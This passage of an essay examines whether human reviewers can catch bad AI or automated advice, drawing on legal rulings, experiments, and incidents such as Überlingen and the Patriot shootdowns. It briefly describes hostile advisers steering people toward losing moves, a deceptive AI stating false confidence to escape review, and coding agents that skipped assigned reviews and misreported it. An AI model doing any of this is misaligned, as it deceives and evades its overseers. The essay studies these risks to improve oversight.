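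The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After the fatal Uber crash, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the test driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking away from the road, so the blame had some basis. But punishing an operator doesn't fix the system, and the next operator may face the same failure.

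### What the law asks of the person

European judges have had to decide whether a person with formal authority over a decision was really making it. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked the credit agency, SCHUFA, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

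The German court that referred the case had found that a low credit score almost always led to a loan refusal. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. EU law still allows such decisions in some circumstances, including with the person's explicit consent.

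In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court considered real authority rather than formal authority. That makes it harder for a lender to escape the rules by having an employee take the final step. But a high rate of agreement is an imperfect sign of rubber-stamping. An employee who studies every file and finds that the score is nearly always right will agree with it as often as one who never opens a file. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to know how long they spend on each case or what they do when the score is wrong.

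Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to give the person real authority in advance. Developers must build high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

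These duties don't apply yet. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 covers information and the power to override, but it does not limit how many cases a reviewer may have to handle. A reviewer who is aware of automation bias may also still fail to resist it. In an opinion article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan warn that human oversight alone can create a false sense of security. They want organisations to specify what the reviewer should protect, what expertise that requires, and whether she can override the system or only report a problem. They would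 also involve people in decisions such as approving a refund, but not in minor tasks such as helping a customer find a form.

Green would go further and put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task before using it for important decisions, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If the evidence was missing or the algorithm violated people's rights, adding a human reviewer would not make using it acceptable.

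His proposal still relies on people to prevent harm, but they act before the algorithm makes any recommendations. They are choosing the question, because they decide whether to put a whole class of questions to the algorithm. A panel that spends a month on one system has more time than a caseworker who gets five minutes per claim, though it could also run short if hundreds of agencies applied at once.

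## Whether people can tell bad advice from good

People who favour vetting, such as Christiano, would expect reviewers to pass the test that Green proposes for government agencies, while those who call the human a speed bump would expect reviewers to let most bad advice through. Researchers have tested this by mixing wrong answers with right ones and counting how many wrong ones people accept. The results vary widely, and the difficulty of the check explains only part of the variation.

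### Court cases that don't exist

A lawyer can usually find out whether a court case exists by typing its name into a legal database. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because their brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. He later told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make cases up.

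Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps an online database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, but lawyers wrote many of the others.

The database doesn't show how often people skip the check, because it leaves out lawyers who look up a case, fail to find it and delete the citation. Somebody did eventually look up the cases it does include, often the opposing lawyer or the judge. The opposing lawyer wanted to find something wrong with the brief, while the person who filed it was trying to get it finished.

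### Debt claims that nobody contests

A court can grant a default judgment, a ruling for the party that sued, when the other party never replies. Defendants reply in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court studied in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), so court staff have to find the mistakes themselves. They spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, a defect such as a claim filed too late should have stopped the judgment altogether, and in 10% the court should have awarded less money.

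The team built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out relevant quotations and tables from the case file. Ordinary software then searches the original documents for each one and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation from what is left. The reviewer sees the quotation beside the recommendation and can open the page it came from.

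The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases, averaging about 55 pages, with a limit of ten minutes per case. The researchers decided at random who would see the assistant's recommendations and who would have only the case files, and compared 204 case reviews of each kind. Students with the assistant judged the requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9% less time. The table gives the share of correct judgements on five of the seven requirements:

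| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim came in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from these errors.

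Even so, the students using the assistant barely beat the assistant working alone. Averaged over all seven requirements, they were wrong about 6.3% of the time and it was wrong about 7.3%. If they corrected more than half of its mistakes, they must also have wrongly overruled it in more than 2.6% of all their judgements. As in the off-switch game, a person who blocks bad recommendations also blocks good ones. But wrongly accepting a claim can do more harm than wrongly returning one, because a company can refile a sound claim, while a debtor may lose part of her wages to a claim that should have failed. In the 18 reviews where the company had asked for too much, students with the assistant noticed 94% of the time and students without it 61%.

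### Why the students looked

Both the students and the lawyers could find out whether the advice was good by looking at a document. The students had the relevant sentence on the screen, while the lawyer in the Avianca case had to leave the chatbot and search elsewhere. The students were also unlikely to be shown invented text, as he was, because the software discarded any quotation that wasn't in the file. They mostly had to decide whether a real quotation supported the recommendation and whether the assistant had overlooked another one.

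The students also had nothing else to do for those hours, and the website asked them about each requirement in turn. Court staff had no such checklist in their standard procedure. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had disqualifying defects. Students without the assistant rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. Neither group had AI help, so the checklist and the extra time may explain much of the difference.

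If reviewers had only four minutes a case, they might do less well than the students did. The assistant might also be more valuable, because reviewers without it would have to skip more of the file. Worledge and colleagues raise the issues of time pressure and the students' inexperience, and want the assistant tested under more realistic conditions.

### Answers that take research to check

Advice is harder to check when the relevant facts are spread across several websites and the adviser has chosen which ones to visit. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their AI agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web, but much of what participants had to judge was a finished answer to a question, like the answers an adviser gives.

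One question in the first study was how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and they still didn't get the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of presenting the agent's work. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A reasonable plan can still fail because the agent misread one page, and a flowchart of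 the plan doesn't show that mistake.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements, with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is too small a change to mean much with so few people. The detailed scores imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64.

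The new display put a green tick beside a requirement if the agent had recorded the requirement as met, whether or not it was. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks may have made people more confident. The Los Angeles assistant also presented evidence neatly, but it quoted word for word from documents that other people had written, whereas the ticks often summarised the agent's own account of its work.

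### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let reviewers gather their own evidence. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic test, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a mistake but passed the test. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent before submitting it.

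In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would have seen a balance of 50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the mistake.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden mistake. Participants fixed it in 28, or 39%. They tried to check the code in nearly all of them, and most of the failures came later:

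| How far the participant got | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that could expose the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two by other means, such as reading and editing the code. In five attempts, they saw the evidence but misread it.

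Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed the mistake, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure. The time they took was a better sign. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the mistake and 5.8 when they didn't, though finding and fixing a mistake itself takes time. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably predict who would miss one.

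The success rate also rose with skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall average of 39% depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers planted. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had felt higher.

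### Wrong diagnoses

A doctor can't check a diagnosis by trying it on a test example. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to work through six written cases. All of them had taken a course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One could consult correct ChatGPT recommendations on every case, while the other could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three cases.

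The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect the second group's scores on the three cases with correct advice, they lowered its scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

Some of that loss may not be automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice, which could have lifted its score above what doctors would have scored alone. To isolate automation bias, researchers would need a third group with no advice, and would count the cases that this group got right and the misled doctors got wrong. The trial is still good evidence that AI errors can mislead even doctors trained in AI. These doctors were also better placed to judge advice than the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial, who often failed to pick out a correct condition that the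 model had named.

### Advisers that may want you to lose

No adviser in these experiments tailored its errors to the reader. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to study an adviser that does. A player gets advice from a program far better at chess than she is. The program may be built to help her win or to make her lose, and she knows only the odds of each.

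Suppose a player wins half her games without help, 90% if she follows a friendly adviser and 10% if she follows a hostile one. If 40% of advisers are friendly and she follows every adviser she gets, she wins 42% of her games, so she would do better to ignore them all. But if she can judge advisers well enough to follow 70% of the friendly ones and only 30% of the hostile ones, she wins 54%. With that level of judgement, she gains from listening as long as more than 30% of advisers are friendly. Miller and colleagues would look for this threshold. The lower it is, the better the prospects for using a powerful Oracle that might be hostile.

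A hostile adviser can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, when it is too late to recover. A friendly adviser may have to recommend a weaker move that the player will trust, because the best move can look bizarre even to an expert. A hostile adviser can also say anything a friendly one says to prove its good faith.

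The paper reports no games. Members of the LessWrong forum tried something similar in 2023, with people as the advisers. In "Deception Chess", a weak player faced a stronger opponent and consulted several experts, some of whom secretly wanted him to lose. The organiser published only a handful of games. A player who wins half his games by luck will win three in a row one time in eight, so a few results can't establish whether anyone can reliably spot the liars. Chess also gives the player fewer ways to check advice than most jobs do. He can't take back a move after seeing the reply, whereas the engineer can test a suspicious dose in harvested pipes.

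### People and AI together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came when the task was to make a decision, and there were gains when the task was to create something. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

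These averages count against vetting, because reviewing an adviser's answer is a decision and advisers are improving. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many used AI systems much simpler than today's. The law students' results are more recent and more encouraging. The assistant alone did better than the students alone on every requirement, and students working with it matched or beat it on all but one, though Worledge and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage over the assistant alone. They think this kind of help suits tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than she could find it.

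An average score also gives every mistake the same weight, but a reviewer who is right less often can prevent more harm, as in the off-switch game. None of these experiments measured how well people do when one rare mistake matters more than all the others.

### Reviewing more than people can read

Outside the laboratory, reviewers also have to keep up with the volume of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose management had issued a "2x" mandate for work with AI. The developers submit each code change as a "pull request", which colleagues can review before it joins the main version. As AI came to write about 90% of these requests, their number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many requests to review.

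The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 requests at the start, there were later 310. The number that people reviewed therefore rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers' approvals without a comment also roughly doubled.

Some of the figures are more reassuring. After adjusting for author, date and size, AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, so reviewers didn't simply approve them without scrutiny. But these figures measure how much people reviewed, and a reviewer may read carefully and approve without commenting. They don't show how many more bugs got past review.

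Other evidence suggests that this company isn't unusual. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made with AI closed without any explicit review. Developers with little stake in the code got these requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

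*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor equally instead of each request, so a few very productive people seem to account for it. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. Only about half of their work was reviewed in early 2024, before they had such tools, so their habits explain part of the difference and the agents explain at most the rest.

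An organisation that can't review every answer could have people check only those most likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this kind of policy on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone's kidneys had failed after a scan. Two AI systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and the second only 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have expected both to need about the same amount of review. The policy depends on a signal that separates the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. If that signal is the AI's stated confidence, a deceptive AI could keep a false answer from being reviewed by stating high confidence in it.

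### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who reads the adviser's answer before forming her own may look for reasons to agree with it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that the reviewer's judgement is then no longer independent of the adviser's. The reviewer can avoid this by writing down her own answer before she reads the adviser's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to choose first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction will probably leave them out.

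This method needs a reviewer who can at least attempt the question. The engineer can write down the range of doses she would expect and then ask why the adviser's figure lies outside it, but a patient with a strange rash has no first answer to write down. The method also loses much of the time the adviser was supposed to save, so it is hard to use on 300 pull requests. Miller and colleagues suggest the same order for their chess player, partly because it would show how often the advice changes her mind.

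### Planting mistakes

An organisation can slip known mistakes in among the adviser's real answers and count how many its reviewers catch. That gives it an estimate of their miss rate, which it can't get from their confidence. But reviewers may be better at catching planted mistakes than the adviser's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio to test for this:

ratio = share of all answers that are wrong and get through ÷ (adviser's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on planted mistakes)

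Suppose the adviser is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of planted mistakes. If she misses the adviser's own mistakes at the same rate, 2% of all answers will be wrong and get past her. If thorough checking afterwards finds that 6% did, she misses the adviser's own mistakes three times as often as planted ones, perhaps because she and the adviser learned from the same textbook. To make this comparison, someone has to plant the mistakes without the adviser's help, and the organisation needs a set of cases where it knows the right answers.

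Planted mistakes may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Mistakes are also rare in the advice of a very reliable adviser, and planting some makes them more common.

Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence of this with AI. After the first three tasks, they showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden mistakes that participants fixed then rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). Participants didn't check more often, but they recognised more of the mistakes. Their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

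The effect of catching the agent in an obvious error seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task came immediately after one in which the code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the true difference could be much smaller. If it is close to that large, an organisation would have to plant mistakes often to keep reviewers alert, and reviewers would spend much of their day finding harmless planted errors.

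### Getting evidence from somewhere else

In the coding study, participants fixed the hidden mistake in 26 of the 35 attempts where they had first produced a result that could expose it, and in 2 of the 36 where they hadn't. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups, and someone who understands the task well is more likely both to think of the right test and to repair the code. But the gap is so large that requiring a relevant test seems worth trying. A company could accept an approval only if the reviewer names one requirement that the standard test doesn't cover and shows what happened when she tested it.

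The reviewer shouldn't leave the checking to the adviser. Some participants asked the coding agent to check its own work, as the lawyer had asked ChatGPT about the invented case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap. An adviser can still help by suggesting tests, as long as the reviewer understands them and sees the results herself.

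Ghanem points out that a second AI may share the adviser's mistakes even if it comes from a different company. A program that follows fixed rules, like the one that searched the Los Angeles case files for each quotation, doesn't have that problem, but it can find only the kind of error it was built to find. A formal proof is a stronger check, but few recommendations come with one.

More evidence doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. People also overlook contradicting evidence, as the five attempts with misread results show. Writing down the expected result beforehand helps, as with the engineer's limit on lead. For the refund task, that result would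 have been a balance of zero.

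## Whether people with the final say use it

A reviewer can recognise bad advice and still fail to stop it. Gaube and colleagues point out that to step in, a reviewer must understand that something is wrong and have the control to change it. The reviewer must also be willing to use that control.

Suppose lead is rising in the engineer's trial district. She may see the readings and keep the new dose anyway, because her manager has already told the newspapers that the change worked. Or she may decide to go back to the old dose, but only after people have drunk the water. Bad advice does harm in both cases. In a third case, she never manages to make the change because nobody at the plant can run the new dosing pump. This lack of skill blocks good advice as well as bad, unless she tries anyway and botches the job.

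People sometimes follow a machine that they have good reason to doubt. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. With half of them, it got lost on the way. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left by the door they had come in through. Some may have guessed that the fire wasn't real, but those who had seen the robot get lost had enough evidence to ignore it.

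### The officer who didn't believe the satellites

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether this was an attack. He told them it was a malfunction. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

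Petrov had only minutes to report, since a missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive and Soviet leaders would need most of that time to respond. But he told the BBC in 2013 that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting. He also had information the computer lacked. Radar operators had seen nothing, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He was an engineer who knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. He had no authority to launch or call off anything, but his superiors would start from his report.

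Petrov admitted that he was never certain the alarm was false. He thought his colleagues, who were professional soldiers trained to obey, would have reported an attack if they had been on shift. If he was right about them, the check worked because he happened to be on shift that night. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody knows whether his decision alone prevented a war. We can't estimate from one success how often people in his position would override a false alarm or dismiss a true one.

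### Call screeners who overrode the score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has better records of ordinary staff doing their usual work. Screeners on its child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for each family, which estimated the risk that a child would be taken into care or that someone would report the family again. If the score for a child going into care was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

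The county later discovered a glitch that had fed the model wrong information, often by replacing parts of a family's history with zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined what the screeners had done when the displayed score was wrong. They used records of 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

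Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. The gap in investigation rates between correctly and wrongly labelled cases must be somewhat larger than nine points, because the 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases.

Screeners did better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate families that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The social workers' findings support these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social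 workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. Most of the errors were small, and even a correct score could be a poor guide to a child's safety. The findings also come from a working office rather than an experiment, so they can't establish which of the screeners' advantages mattered most.

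The screeners had considerable advantages. They had heard the call, and they had time to open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. They also had the authority to disagree with the scores, within limits, and the county didn't expect them to follow every one. They didn't need to suspect a glitch, because someone who reads the file and decides what the family needs can correct a wrong score without noticing that it is wrong.

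### Claims denied at 1.2 seconds each

The doctors who reviewed some claims for the American insurer Cigna had at least as much formal authority as the screeners. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on software called PxDx, which compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna covered for that diagnosis. It passed mismatches to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told them he could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

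Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures by automatically approving claims with matching codes. It later added that the software is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. However, patients whose claims are rejected may still face a bill.

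Doctors who deny 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each need 100 hours. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one doctor, so Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors or send them fewer claims.

The doctors did not stop the software, although no emergency prevented them. A doctor could have opened a file, and didn't need a supervisor's permission to approve a claim. But she would have had no particular reason to suspect the claim in front of her, and the company had built a process in which nobody expected her to look. Saying that she refused to stop the software therefore puts too much of the responsibility on her. The doctors had formal authority, but in practice the software determined the outcome. The Allegheny screeners needed permission to override and still used their judgement far more, so the right to refuse does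 little by itself.

### A minute to decide whether to fire

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile diving at the battery. The crew had the authority to fire in self-defence, about a minute to decide and very little other information. The jet didn't answer the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because its equipment was faulty, and the battery didn't yet have its own communications link to headquarters. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew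 had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

This crew could have refused to fire, but couldn't find out in time whether they should. If a real anti-radar missile had been coming, waiting could have killed them. The crew in the second shootdown may not have decided to fire at all. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed what looked like a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers moved from standby to ready as a precaution. The battery was set to fire automatically, and it fired once the launchers were ready.

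A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack. But during the campaign, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so even a very low rate of false alarms put many friendly crews at risk. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

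### The collision over Überlingen

Civil aviation drew the opposite lesson from an accident the year before. Airliners carry a warning system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks the radio transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS only gives advice, and the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre.

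On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mainly schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while maintenance limited his own conflict-warning system, and he noticed the danger late. The last 50 seconds went as follows, in the German investigators' reconstruction:

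| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending because of TCAS |
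| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's crew followed their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's co-pilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was sending them down.

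The crew wasn't being reckless, since their manual described the controller's instructions and looking out of the window as the most important protections against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators criticised international rules for being incomplete and partly contradictory on this point. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines jumbo jet descended on a controller's mistaken instruction while its TCAS advised a climb. It narrowly missed another of the airline's jets, which was descending as its own TCAS advised. The violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

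Since November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, has told pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

### Why freedom to choose made things worse

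The case for having a person carry out an AI's advice assumes that refusing the advice leaves things roughly as they were. When the water engineer ignores a recommendation, the city's water supply stays the same. In the off-switch game, switching the robot off has a payoff of zero. But the crews of two aircraft on a collision course have no such safe option, because they may collide if they do nothing.

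Each crew's best choice also depended on what the other crew did. Climbing was safe for the Tupolev if the Boeing descended and deadly if the Boeing climbed too. The pilots could not settle this by talking to each other in 36 seconds, but the two TCAS units had already coordinated their instructions. Following the controller could also have worked if both crews had done it, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed underneath. The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

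Suppose each crew independently does the opposite of its TCAS advice with probability d. The two manoeuvres clash when exactly one crew does so, which has a probability of 2d(1 − d). That is 18% if crews disobey 10% of the time, and about 2% if they disobey 1% of the time. Suppose also that TCAS itself chooses a bad pair of manoeuvres once in 1,000 encounters. Crews that always obey face a risk of 0.1%, about a twentieth of the risk when each crew disobeys once in 100 encounters. Discretion would lower the risk only if pilots disobeyed almost exclusively when the advice was wrong, and both crews did so together.

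Pilots have little information for making that judgement. The collision happened at night, and the controller had told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was approaching from the left. The controller had no display of what TCAS was advising. The earliest he could have learned of the Boeing's descent was from its radio call 13 seconds before the collision, and he may not have heard it.

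In 2009 Airbus reduced the pilot's role further by introducing an autopilot function that flies the TCAS manoeuvre while the crew watches and can take over. Engineers also revised the TCAS software so that it can detect more reliably when one aircraft isn't following its advice, and reverse the instruction to the other. Both changes allow for the possibility that a pilot will respond wrongly.

The TCAS case is strong evidence against leaving every final decision to whoever carries it out, but it doesn't justify obeying every adviser in the same way. TCAS answers one narrow question with a few possible instructions, and engineers and regulators tested it for years before telling pilots to obey it. People still decided when to trust the machine, but they could do so on the ground, with time to weigh the evidence. Nobody has tested a general-purpose chatbot's advice in that way. A rule of obedience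 would also be disastrous if the adviser were hostile, because it could tell both pilots to climb.

The rule also explains why the Patriot task force could reasonably recommend the reverse. In a war with nine ballistic missiles and thousands of friendly flights, holding fire is usually right, and one crew's decision to wait doesn't cause a disaster when another crew obeys its system. If dozens of missiles were arriving at once, the army might need a rule closer to the pilots'.

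### Approving what a coding agent does

The largest current records of people using a final say come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many of them ask permission before each step. Approving a step resembles acting on advice, but it takes only a click, and the agent does the rest at its own speed. Someone acting on advice has to do the work herself. Nothing happens until she does, and she may notice something odd on the way. These records are therefore a warning about what happens when carrying out advice becomes very easy, but they don't measure how often people refuse advice in general.

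In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people who approve prompts all day stop paying close attention to them. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97%. Both articles promote a mode that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check, so the company had an interest in making manual approval look careless.

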